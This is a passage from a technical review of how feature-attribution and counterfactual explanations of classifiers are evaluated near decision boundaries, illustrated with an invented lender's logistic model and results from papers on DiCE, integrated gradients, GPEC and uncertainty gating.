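A's perfect score is partly a coincidence, but almost any explanation would score well for A because its probability is already 0.525. An explanation that recommended no change at all would score 0.95 for A and 0.04 for B. Prescriptivity is therefore a poor test of explanations near the boundary, because nearly every explanation would pass.

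Prescriptivity allows several features to move together, so an interaction can affect the result. But it checks only one landing point, and a linear explanation cannot describe the interaction. The landing point also doesn't have to be possible. For B, the false explanation gives a debt of −£1,500.

### DiCE: guessing the boundary from examples

A set of counterfactuals contains no equation to solve or follow, so it needs another kind of test. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) introduced DiCE, which generates several counterfactuals for one input that are meant to be close to it but different from one another. They then asked how well someone could guess the nearby boundary from these examples.

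In place of a person, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives any new point the class of the closest example it has. Its only examples were the original input and up to ten counterfactuals. They tested it on 1,000 random points within a fixed distance of the input and compared its answers with the model's. Their main measure was F1 for the counterfactual class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

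Precision is the share of points an explanation assigns to a class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's points that the explanation assigns to it. A point belongs to the class the model gives it, even if the true outcome differs.

On the Adult-Income census data, four DiCE counterfactuals gave an F1 of 0.44 at the smallest distance, compared with 0.19 for LIME's linear model, which was trained on 5,000 samples. DiCE also had the higher F1 in most other settings. The exception was LendingClub, a set of loan records, where LIME had the higher F1 at the smallest distance when DiCE used ten counterfactuals. DiCE's precision there was 0.61 against LIME's 0.19, but its examples missed many points in the counterfactual class. Mothilal and colleagues think LIME assigned most of the points to that class, which raises recall but lowers precision.

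DiCE tries to make its examples different from one another, but this contributed little to these scores. When versions of the method without this feature could find enough distinct counterfactuals, they scored about as well, except on LendingClub.

The nearest-neighbour test also conflicts with the usual aim of finding the smallest change. With one counterfactual, the nearest-neighbour classifier places its boundary halfway between the input and the counterfactual. B's closest counterfactual is on the model's boundary, 1.79 units away, so the classifier would put its boundary 0.89 units from B. Within two units of B, it would refuse about 23% of points, while the model refuses about 2%, and the F1 would be 0.17. A counterfactual twice as far away would reproduce the model's boundary exactly, but it would have an income of −£2,000. For A, halving the distance moves the boundary by only 0.02,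 which hardly matters.

As with CLEAR, some test points combine features that seldom or never occur together, because Mothilal and colleagues drew continuous features at random within the sphere and categorical ones at random from all their possible values. The nearest-neighbour classifier also has so few examples that it can only crudely represent a curved boundary or an interaction between features. Mothilal and colleagues did not test whether people extrapolate from examples as this classifier does, and left that to later experiments.

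### Features that people cannot change

None of the three scores measures whether a person could make the changes an explanation describes. CLEAR's diabetes report included the younger age at which the patient's classification would change. One of DiCE's counterfactuals for a bail applicant changed only their race. More than a third of DiCE's counterfactuals that changed someone's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age.

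An explanation can recommend a change that a person cannot make. In one example from *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, a 2026 paper on explaining ensembles of decision trees, an applicant is advised to raise the average age of their accounts from 38 to 74 months, which would mean having opened them three years earlier. When the paper required recommendations that a person could act on, the success rates of two existing counterfactual methods fell, from 99% to 41% for NICE and from 97% to 43% for FACE.

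Lists of feature contributions have a similar limitation. In an insurance case from *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), six of the ten features in each of the SHAP and LIME lists were ones the policyholder could not change or could not know before a loss. The other four SHAP contributions summed to about −0.002, which suggests that the policyholder could do little to lower the predicted loss ratio. Yet some combinations of changes would have cut it from 0.40 to between 0.17 and 0.34, depending on the combination.

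Whether a test should include features that a person can't change, such as race, depends on its purpose. If the explanations are meant to advise applicants, the test should leave these features out, since applicants can't act on them. An auditor should include them, because a counterfactual that changes only someone's race is strong evidence about the model.

### Do counterfactuals explain enough?

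White and d'Avila Garcez, who invented CLEAR, have also argued that counterfactuals are poor explanations on their own. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) gives the example of a Mr Jones who was refused a loan on a salary of $32,000 and would have got it on $35,000. The bank's model might ignore his salary until it reaches exactly $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual doesn't show which of these is true, how much each feature matters, or how the features interact. White and d'Avila Garcez therefore want an approximately true equation from which the counterfactuals follow, and they compare a list of counterfactuals to physics without its equations.

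We can sometimes fill these gaps if we know that the model is simple. A would lose the loan at an income of 0.95 or a debt of 1, and if we know that the lender's boundary is a straight line, those two facts determine it.

Without such knowledge, the objection is sound, but the remedy is often unavailable. By CLEAR's measure, only 39% of the changes its equations implied on the credit data were accurate enough, rising to 55% after it learned from the boundary points. White and d'Avila Garcez also accept that a sufficiently accurate equation may be too complicated for a bank's customers. They would give the full equation to data scientists and something simpler to everyone else.

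The objection is much weaker against using counterfactuals as tests, because a test point does not have to explain anything. A single clear failure is enough to show that an explanation is wrong. White and d'Avila Garcez use counterfactuals this way themselves. In their example from the census data, changing one person's status to married raised the model's probability of a high income from 0.26 to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61. Passing a few such tests proves much less than failing one, as the lender's hidden interaction term shows.

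### Scores from 2025 and 2026

No single score has replaced these three. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found 362 papers that each proposed a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one. It lists practical thresholds and how to combine several measures as open questions.

Even researchers who invent methods that sample at the boundary have tended to keep older scores, as Khadka and colleagues did with ABLE. *ExpProof* (2025), which concerns explanations of confidential models, reports that its variant of LIME, BorderLIME, consistently beat standard LIME, but it too measured how closely the explanation's predictions matched the model's on neighbouring points.

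A score that does concentrate on the boundary comes from work on splitting neural networks into smaller components. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether the components, taken together, still made the original network's decisions. They define the disagreement as

Dis = Pr[F′(x) ≠ F(x), given that x is within τ of F's boundary],

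where F is the original network and F′ the version made of components. Replacing F′ with a surrogate turns this into a test of an explanation. The exact distance to the boundary is usually impractical to compute, so Lee and colleagues select inputs for which the network's two highest class scores are close together. Their formula counts wrong decisions near the boundary but not how far the surrogate's boundary is from the real one. It also leaves out disagreements elsewhere, which have to be estimated separately.

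Burger measures probabilities instead of decisions and compares the surrogate with a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's mean squared error)/(baseline's mean squared error).

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, and 0 means no improvement on the baseline, which predicts the same average probability everywhere. In the half-moons experiment, the surrogates' average skill was 0.74 over the whole sample but only 0.26 close to the boundary points they were meant to explain. At those points, the surrogates' probabilities were off by 0.19 on average. An error that large can place a boundary point well inside one class.

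Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, also consider where a counterfactual ends up after it crosses the boundary. They approximate the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the two highest class scores by how steeply that gap changes. For the invented lender, this gives the exact distance. They also measure the distance to the twentieth-nearest example of the target class, which is large where the class has little data. They count a change of decision as "supported" only if it ends near enough to real examples of the new class.

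They also ran the same limited search for counterfactuals on pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy. Two models that recognised handwritten digits differed by about one percentage point in accuracy, but by 65 points in the share of cases where the search changed the decision. A low success rate may therefore reflect the model as much as the explanation method.

For images, *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) uses a second model to detect accidental flips. It trains a copy of the classifier from different starting weights and computes

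non-adversarial rate = (flips that also work on the copy)/(flips that work on the original).

A change that flips only the original model's prediction probably exploits a quirk of its training. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same rate and also requires the change to run almost perpendicular to the local boundary. These checks address unrealistic inputs, which CLEAR, LEAF and DiCE largely ignored. But a change that flips both models' predictions could still depend on a feature that nobody can change.

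The ranking of two explanations can depend on which score an auditor uses. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common measures that are not based on the boundary. The first checks whether the model keeps its prediction when it receives only the features that the explanation selected. The second measures how far the prediction falls when those features are removed. The third compares the attributions with the changes in output after random perturbations. Any two of these measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

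Boundary scores can conflict in the same way. A nearly correct explanation, z″ = 2a − b − 0.9, has the right slope but puts the boundary slightly too far from A. Its boundary error for debt is 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the false explanation, but it scores 0.95 on prescriptivity while the false explanation scores 1.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices: which inputs to compare, what counts as a good result, and how to combine the results. They argue that these choices must be justified by what the explanation is used for. In the United States, for example, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Prescriptivity would be a poor check on those reasons because it gives a perfect score to an explanation that wrongly counts debt in A's favour.

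## The claim that explanations say most where the model is undecided

All of these scores concern the decision boundary or the model's outputs around an input. A separate claim, based on the predicted probability, is that an explanation is most informative for uncertain cases. Applicants near the boundary are uncertain cases only if the decision threshold is near 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, applicants on the boundary have a predicted probability of 0.9, so they are not uncertain cases.

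### The slope of the logistic curve

The mathematical argument for the claim starts from how fast p changes when a feature changes. For income in the lender's model, the chain rule gives

∂p/∂a = (∂z/∂a) × (dp/dz) = 2 × p(1 − p),

because differentiating the sigmoid gives

dp/dz = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = p(1 − p).

In any logistic model, the slope of p in a feature is therefore the feature's weight times p(1 − p). This factor equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so the slope is steepest at p = 0.5, where it is a quarter of the weight. It is 96% of its maximum at 0.4 and 0.6, 36% at 0.9 and 4% at 0.99. This is why LIME's coefficient for income, with a very narrow neighbourhood, was about 0.50 for A but only 0.035 for B.

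This affects how easily a test can expose a bad explanation. Suppose an explanation wrongly leaves out income. Raising A's income would readily expose the mistake, but raising B's would barely change B's probability, so the mistake would be easy to miss.

A second argument uses entropy, a measure of how open an outcome is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy rises as the class probabilities become more equal, which is why *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes it among its measures of uncertainty. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. For A it is 0.998 bits and for B 0.13 bits. A's outcome is more uncertain than B's, so an explanation of A may seem to offer more.

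But this entropy measures uncertainty about whether the applicant will repay, not about how the model works. A loan officer who has never seen the formula may know as little about why the model approved B as about why it approved A. High entropy is a good reason to collect more facts about A, but it gives little reason to expect an explanation of the model to be more informative for A than for B.

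### Other scales

The slope argument also depends on measuring the output as a probability. The table shows the same model's slope in income on other output scales.

| Output | Applicant A | Applicant B | Where the slope is steepest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 0.50 | 0.035 | p = 0.5 |
| Score, z | 2 | 2 | The same everywhere |
| Odds of repayment, p/(1 − p) | 2.2 | 109 | p near 1 |
| Break-even interest rate, 1/p − 1 | −1.8 | −0.037 | p near 0 |

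None of these scales is wrong. A lender that sets a separate interest rate for each applicant has good reason to use the last one, on which the riskiest applicants, rather than the uncertain ones, are the most sensitive. The slope in income is −2 times the slope in debt for both applicants on every scale, so the relative importance of the two features doesn't change. Part of A's apparent advantage therefore comes from the choice of scale.

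A is closer to the boundary than B on any scale. But this is a reason to test explanations near the boundary, whatever the probability is there.

The peak at 0.5 also comes from the logistic formula. Nagler proposed an alternative in 1994, called scobit or skewed logit, in which

p = 1 − 1/(1 + e^z)^α.

With α = 1 this is the ordinary logistic model. With α = 0.25 the slope is steepest at p ≈ 0.33, and with α = 4 at p ≈ 0.59. Williams (2020), in *Alternatives to Logistic Regression (Brief Overview)*, reproduces Nagler's abstract, which reports that people with less than an even chance of voting responded most to changes in their circumstances. Williams has never seen anyone use the model outside the article that introduced it, and in one example about car mileage in the manual for Stata's *scobit* command, it fits no better than the ordinary logistic model. Scobit probably has little practical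 importance, but it shows that a logistic model's peak at 0.5 is an assumption of the model, not a discovery about applicants.

With many classes, the slope can be near zero where the model is most undecided. The slope of a class's probability with respect to its own score is still p(1 − p), but a model completely undecided among K classes gives each a probability of 1/K. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), which concerns statistical models of choices among many options, notes that the slope is steepest at this point only when K = 2. For a network completely undecided among 1,000 classes, entropy is at its maximum of about 10 bits, but the slope is only 0.001. The slope and entropy arguments then lead to different choices of input.

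### Saturation and integrated gradients

In a neural network, switching from probabilities to scores does not always remove the flattening. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, studied an image classifier that assigned a probability of 0.994 to the correct class for a photograph of a camera. They computed the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997, so the large gradients were in parts of the image that the classification did not need.

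To see how common saturation was, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random images and scaled each from black to full brightness. For most images, the probability had stopped rising by about 20% of full brightness. The scores fed into the squashing function flattened too, so that function was not the only cause. The curves also flattened for images whose final probability was well below 1, so an intermediate probability does not guarantee a responsive model. They hypothesize that gradients flatten once the network has learned a feature well and the input is far from the decision boundary.

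Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path instead of relying on the one at the input. The path runs from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x. The contribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output and α the fraction of the path covered. The contributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

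Suppose the baseline for the lender's model is an applicant with no income and no debt, whose probability is 0.269. B's income then contributes 0.856 and B's debt −0.143, which sum to 0.713, the difference between B's probability of 0.982 and the baseline. A's income contributes 0.466 and A's debt −0.210, which sum to 0.256. B's prediction is more confident and has the larger income contribution and the larger total, even though B's slope is fourteen times smaller than A's. There can therefore be a lot to explain about a confident prediction if the explanation covers the whole change from the baseline.

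### Which part of the path matters

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, examined how much the flat part of the path contributes. For 2,500 images and three standard networks, they split each path at the point where the score had completed 90% of its rise and computed separate attributions for the two parts.

To compare the attributions, they blanked out pixels once from most to least important and once from least to most important, recording the model's output as they went. A larger area between the two output curves means a more faithful attribution.

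| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the path before the 90% point | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of the later attribution relative to the earlier | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Faithfulness, earlier part | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Faithfulness, later part | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Faithfulness, whole path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |

The later part accounts for only a tenth of the rise in the score, yet its attribution is larger than the earlier part's. This is possible because large positive and negative contributions cancel when added. The two parts also pointed in different directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.26 and 0.47. In the lender's model they would point in the same direction, because the ratio of the slopes never changes.

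Dropping the later part of the path improved faithfulness by 11% to 17% compared with using the whole path, and made attributions less sensitive to small random changes in the image. Miglani and colleagues worked with scores, but they note that using probabilities multiplies each gradient by roughly p(1 − p). This factor can suppress the flat part of the path when p approaches 1, though it does not remove saturation in general.

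Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replaced the cut at 90% with a continuous weight. Their method, IDG, multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing along the path:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) × (dF/dα) dα.

Stretches where the output barely changes then contribute almost nothing. IDG also takes more of its samples where the output rises fastest, because evenly spaced samples can miss a short rise.

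Walker and colleagues tested IDG on 5,000 images, five from each of 1,000 classes, with three networks. One test, insertion, starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good ranking raises the probability quickly. Another, deletion, starts from the original image and removes those pixels first. For ResNet101, the insertion score was 0.498 for integrated gradients, 0.535 for Miglani and colleagues' method, which uses only the earlier part of the path, and 0.592 for IDG. The deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.181, 0.148 and 0.108. IDG beat the four other methods on all four tests with every network.

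The weighting accounted for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison on ResNet101, the weighting alone raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546, denser sampling alone raised it to 0.532, and the two together raised it to 0.586.

Weighting the path can also break completeness, the property that contributions sum to the change in output, as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows. Under IDG's formula, this can happen even when the output never falls, although Walker and colleagues state otherwise. If the output rose in a straight line from 0 to 0.5, IDG's contributions would total 0.25 rather than 0.5. This doesn't affect the insertion and deletion tests, which use only the order of the pixels.

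### Points on a path are not uncertain cases

These experiments concern intermediate outputs along an artificial path, and they do not compare explanations of uncertain inputs with those of confident ones. B's path passes p = 0.5 at an income of £6,000 and a debt of £2,000, but B is a confident case, and the point on the path is not a real applicant. A photograph of a submarine at 10% brightness may produce an intermediate output, but it isn't a photograph that could show either a submarine or a whale.

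The steepest part of the path is also not necessarily where the decision changes. Miglani and colleagues divided the path by the score of one class, and that score can climb steeply while another class still scores higher, or after the class already has the highest score. Their results are good evidence about where to look when explaining a given prediction, but provide little evidence about which predictions to explain.

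Later papers agree that flat regions, where the model's output barely changes, are a problem, but they disagree on the remedy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes saturation as a well-known weakness of straight paths. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that integrated gradients are near zero if the whole path lies in a flat region, even when a slightly larger change to the input would alter the output.

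In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) want the integration path to avoid steep regions as far as possible. They trained a small network on the half-moons until its output was nearly flat everywhere except at the decision boundary. Points deep inside the same class had almost identical outputs, but integrated gradients gave some of them much larger contributions than others. This happened because some straight paths ran a long way through steep regions, where the two features could collect large contributions of opposite sign that cancelled in the total.

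Their method bends the path so that it accumulates as little change as possible. On photographs of everyday objects, it was more faithful than integrated gradients and the other methods they tried. This only partly conflicts with IDG, because any path between a refused and an approved applicant has to cross the boundary, and IDG also gives little weight to stretches that run alongside it, where the output barely changes. Still, a steep slope does not by itself guarantee a good explanation.

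The newest of these methods improved stability far more than fidelity. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, found that gradients were noisier in the flat stretches at the start and end of the path. Their method divides each change in output among the pixels, almost equally where the gradients are small. Across eleven networks and two image collections, its attributions were about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method and matched the outline of the object about 24% better. Its average lead in fidelity was only 0.44% on the main collection, and it was slightly behind on the other. The strongest rival on fidelity also gives little credit to steps where the output barely changes, so these figures don't contradict the earlier results. They suggest that most of the benefit to fidelity came from reducing the credit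 given to those steps.

### Deliberative explanations

In *Deliberative Explanations* (2019), Wang and Vasconcelos argued that explanations are most necessary for ambiguous inputs, for which more than one prediction would be reasonable. They proposed explanations made up of "insecurities", each consisting of an ambiguous region of the image and the pair of classes involved. For example, one photograph of a glaucous gull produced a region around the legs and belly that could also belong to a California gull or a herring gull, because all three have buff legs and a plain white belly.

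The method has four steps.

1. **Map the classes.** It computes a heat map for each class, showing how much each location in the image supports that class.
2. **Map the difficulty.** It computes another heat map for a score that measures how hard the image is to classify.
3. **Combine.** For each pair of classes that rank highly at the same location, it multiplies their two maps by the difficulty map.
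4. **Select.** It keeps the regions where the product exceeds a threshold.

Wang and Vasconcelos tried three difficulty scores. The first was one minus the classifier's highest probability, and the second was the entropy of its probabilities. The third came from a separate network trained alongside the classifier to predict which images were hard.

Wang and Vasconcelos tested the method on bird photographs and on scenes such as bedrooms and plazas. Since no dataset records what confuses a network, they used parts that different classes share, such as similar beaks, as the correct answers. On the scenes, the average overlap with these parts was 23.8% with the separate network's score, 21.8% with the highest probability and 20.7% with entropy. The separate network also did best on the birds. They recommend avoiding difficulty scores based on the classifier's own probabilities, which counts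 against using those probabilities to decide what needs explaining. On the scenes, leaving out the difficulty map lowered the overlap only from 23.8% to 23.3%.

In a preliminary experiment, crowd workers saw a region and chose which two of five classes were confusable. They agreed with the method for 51.9% of its regions, compared with 26.3% of random regions of the same size. The method evidently finds ambiguities that people can also see.

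None of this tests whether explanations are more informative for uncertain cases, because Wang and Vasconcelos used only the 100 hardest images from each dataset, with no easy images for comparison. The claim is also close to true by definition for this type of explanation, because an explanation of what makes a network uncertain has little to describe when the network is nearly certain. That reasoning does not apply to explanations of which features led to the decision.

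### Explaining the uncertainty itself

Another approach is to attribute the uncertainty to the input's features, much as SHAP attributes the output. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) does this with entropy, as does InfoSHAP, an earlier method it describes. For the lender, such an explanation might show that the prediction for A is uncertain mainly because A's income is low for an approved applicant.

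Explaining entropy by its slope would work badly for the most uncertain cases. In the lender's model, the slope of entropy with respect to the score z is −z × p(1 − p)/ln 2, which is zero at p = 0.5 because entropy peaks there. The slope is steepest at p ≈ 0.18 and p ≈ 0.82. Entropy falls at a rate of about 0.07 bits per unit of income for A and 0.20 for B, so by this measure B's uncertainty responds more to income than A's. SHAP-style methods avoid the problem at 0.5 because they compare the input with other cases instead of using the slope.

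Explanations of epistemic uncertainty give even less support to selecting cases by probability. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes a method that trains several models, computes a feature attribution for each, and reports how much each feature's contribution varies between models. This variation is zero if every model gives an applicant 0.5 with the same attributions, but it may be large if they all give 0.95 with different attributions.

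Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024), in *Ensured*, note that a prediction of 85% can look fairly confident although the model may have little basis for that figure. They propose explanations that identify changes to the input that would make the probability estimate more certain. Such an explanation could be useful at 85% but unnecessary at 50%, if the 50% comes from ambiguity rather than a lack of data.

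More direct evidence comes from *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), which gives each feature a range of possible contributions instead of a single number. In random forests, the ranges tended to be wider when the two highest class probabilities were close together, so explanations tended to be less precise for the more uncertain cases.

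## The case against: explanations near the boundary are unstable

If explanations are less precise for uncertain cases, a test that concentrates on those cases may measure noise. Near the boundary, a model's output can change abruptly between similar cases or depend on chance details of training. A good explanation could then fail the test for reasons that have little to do with how the model classifies people in general.

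Suppose training had left an accidental ripple in the invented lender's score:

z = 2a − b − 1 + 0.2 sin(50a).

The ripple never changes a score by more than 0.2, so the plain formula 2a − b − 1 still describes the model well, and the ripple can't reverse B's approval. But with debt fixed at A's £9,000, the model approves an applicant with an income of £10,000, refuses one with £9,740 and approves one with £9,110. The plain formula wrongly predicts a refusal at £9,110. An auditor who tested only near A would mostly learn about the ripple, which might disappear the next time the lender trained the model.

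Critics who call explanations unstable can mean three different things.

| What changes | What stays the same | What would reduce the instability |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation method's random sample | Model and input | A larger sample or an exact calculation |
| The input, slightly | Model | A smoother model |
| The model, through retraining | Training data and input | Averaging several models |

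Only the instability caused by random sampling is an error in the explanation method. When the input or the model changes, an accurate explanation may have to change too.

### GPEC: a warning from the boundary's shape

*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) describes two patients with similar cholesterol levels and sodium intakes. Both get the same diagnosis, but the boundary near them is so jagged that cholesterol matters most for one and sodium for the other. Hill and colleagues want explanations in such places to carry a warning, which their method, GPEC, calculates from the shape of the boundary.

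1. **Sample.** GPEC finds many points on the model's boundary.
2. **Measure.** For each pair of boundary points m and m′, it estimates the geodesic distance d(m, m′), which is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the boundary. On a straight boundary this is the ordinary distance, and on a curved one it is longer.
3. **Convert.** It turns each distance into a similarity, exp(−λ d(m, m′)), which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones.
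4. **Extend.** The similarity k(x, x′) of any two inputs is a weighted average over all pairs of boundary points. The weights are proportional to exp(−ρ‖x − m‖²) × exp(−ρ‖x′ − m′‖²), so the boundary points nearest the inputs count most.

In the lender's original model, the boundary points nearest to A and B are 0.98 apart, and with λ = 1 their similarity is 0.37. If the boundary wound back and forth between those points and tripled the length of the path, the similarity would fall to 0.05. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a flat stretch of boundary lowers the similarity of every pair of inputs.

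GPEC then fits a Gaussian process, a standard method for estimating an unknown function from a few known values. The function here is a feature's attribution, which GPEC already has for some cases. The variance of its estimate for a new input x is

V(x) = k(x, x) − vᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹v,

where v lists the similarities between x and the cases already explained, K holds the similarities among those cases, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance due to the explanation method's own sampling. The first term is the uncertainty before GPEC has seen any explanations, and the second is the amount those explanations remove. Suppose GPEC has one exact explanation, at A's boundary point, and ρ is very large. The variance at B's boundary point then falls from 1 to 0.86 if the boundary is straight, but only to 0.997 if it winds.

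On a toy boundary that oscillates faster and faster towards the centre, GPEC's uncertainty was highest in the oscillating part, while three other methods gave roughly uniform estimates. Hill and colleagues also simplified real models by penalising complexity during training. GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.665 to 0.250 for boosted trees on German credit data, and from 0.236 to 0.078 for a neural network that read handwritten digits. It barely changed for a larger network trained on small colour photographs (0.029 to 0.028). The contrast with the other methods was also less clear than on the toy boundary, because the uncertainty from BayesLIME, a version of LIME that estimates its own sampling error, fell by almost half on the credit data and by 70% on the digits.

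The formula for V contains no attributions, so if λ and ρ are fixed in advance, as in most of these experiments, GPEC gives the same uncertainty whether the known explanations agree perfectly or contradict one another, provided their sampling errors are the same. GPEC assumes that explanations differ more across a jagged boundary. The experiments show that it detects jaggedness, but they do not test whether explanations are less accurate there.

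### Counterfactuals on a jagged boundary

A jagged boundary causes more obvious trouble for people who act on explanations. In an example from Günther and colleagues, who proposed explanation cards, a loan applicant assumes two things about her account balance. She assumes that saving more than advised would also work (monotonicity) and that the advice will still hold when she is older (stability of the counterfactual). Günther and colleagues add a third assumption, that the same advice would work for similar applicants (stability around the input).

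A random forest can violate all three. Each of its trees splits features at fixed values, so the forest's score is constant inside small boxes and jumps at their edges. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant who works more hours than the counterfactual recommends and falls back into the refused region. They also prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability does not narrow down how the model could behave, and monotonicity alone does not change this.

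By these definitions, the closest counterfactual is unstable even when the boundary is straight. In the lender's original model, the smallest change that gets a refused applicant approved ends on the boundary, so an income £1 lower would mean refusal. The lender can fix this by recommending £100 more than the minimum, but with a random forest, the extra £100 might put the applicant in another box where the model refuses applicants.

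This is a strong argument against giving people bare counterfactuals as advice, but a weaker one against testing explanations on them, because the model does give the counterfactual input a different decision, even if the boundary around it is jagged.

### Uncertainty gating

GPEC has to map the decision boundary before it can flag an unreliable explanation. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) propose a warning sign that takes less computation, the model's epistemic uncertainty. For a random forest, they measure it by the variance of the individual trees' predictions. When it is high, a system could switch to a more thorough explanation method or give no explanation. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) also uses epistemic uncertainty to reject explanations, and aleatoric uncertainty to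 choose between feature importance and counterfactuals.

Mikriukov and colleagues tested four explanation methods on five kinds of model and four tabular datasets, and found that explanations were less stable when epistemic uncertainty was higher. The correlation between stability and uncertainty was stronger than −0.6 in most settings, and on photographs of tomato leaves it was −1.0. It was weaker on the smallest dataset and when they shuffled feature values between cases.

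Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to the inputs at several strengths, averaged uncertainty and stability over all the cases at each strength, and correlated the averages. The correlation of −1.0 therefore means only that average uncertainty kept rising and average stability kept falling as the noise grew. It does not show that the most uncertain cases have the least stable explanations.

Their comparison of individual cases does support this. They sorted the test cases of three datasets into thirds by a random forest's uncertainty, added slight noise to 50 cases from each third, and compared the SHAP rankings of the features before and after. On every dataset, the rankings were most stable in the least uncertain third, somewhat less stable in the middle third, and much less stable in the most uncertain third.

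They also tried leaving the most uncertain cases unexplained. The table shows the percentage of the remaining explanations that were stable, meaning that the rankings before and after the noise had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.7.

| Share of cases left unexplained | Wine quality | Bean varieties | Rice varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.8 | 89.0 | 93.7 |
| 50% | 73.5 | 99.6 | 100 |
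| 90% | 93.2 | 100 | 100 |

Leaving out half the cases also discarded about 40% of the stable explanations. With a neural network and LIME on the wine data, the filter lowered average stability from 0.747 to 0.725. Mikriukov and colleagues think the subjective quality ratings make the model uncertain about wines in general, so its uncertainty barely distinguishes one wine from another.

For two classes, the cases with the very highest variance must have intermediate probabilities. If the trees' predictions average p, their variance cannot exceed p(1 − p), which is 0.249 for A's probability but 0.018 for B's. The results are therefore relevant to uncertain cases. However, the variance may partly reflect ambiguity, because trees can disagree where the classes overlap as well as where data are scarce.

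Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that explanations of low-uncertainty cases are also more faithful, but their evidence for this is weaker. They replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and measured the change in the model's log-odds, which was much larger for low-uncertainty cases. This test compares different cases rather than better and worse explanations of the same case. For example, an applicant with exactly average income and debt correctly gets SHAP contributions of zero in the lender's model. If the typical values are the averages, replacing her features changes nothing, so this correct explanation gets the worst possible score.

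### When the lender retrains the model

Two models can be equally accurate and still classify cases near the boundary differently, because those cases are often a small share of the data. If retraining moved the lender's line from 2a − b = 1 to 2a − b = 1.2, A would lose the loan and B would keep it. If 2% of applicants fell between the two lines, the models' accuracies could differ by at most two percentage points.

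Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured such disagreements on two credit datasets and one car insurance dataset. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models of various designs and kept the best 3%. They also trained 100 copies of the best design that differed only in the random seed. With thresholds that accepted half the applicants, two models from the same set disagreed on 4.35% to 12.7% of decisions.

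The explanations disagreed far more often. The table gives the ranges across datasets and two versions of SHAP.

| For two models from the same set | Differing only in random seed | Best 3% of all designs |
|---|---|---|
| Different top three features, or different signs | 35.6–72.1% | 59.9–83.5% |
| A top-three feature with opposite signs | 0.2–7.9% | 6.6–46.6% |

Epistemic uncertainty did not reliably predict which applicants would get conflicting explanations. Its correlation with agreement between the models' explanations was between −0.17 and 0.23 on two of the datasets, and between −0.58 and −0.34 on the third. Brunet and colleagues point out that a model's prediction, its slope and the position of its nearest boundary can vary independently between models, so models can make the same prediction for different reasons.

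Correlated features make this easy, as Brunet and colleagues show for linear models. Suppose nearly all the lender's applicants owe half their annual income, so that b = a/2. The original score, 2a − b − 1, and a rival score, a + b − 1, then both equal 1.5a − 1. An applicant with a = 4 and b = 2 scores 5 with either model, for a probability of 0.993. With the usual version of SHAP and the same average applicant as before (a = 2, b = 1), the contributions are:

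| | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Rival model | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both models make the same confident prediction for this applicant, but their explanations contradict each other about the role of debt, so excluding uncertain cases would not solve this problem.

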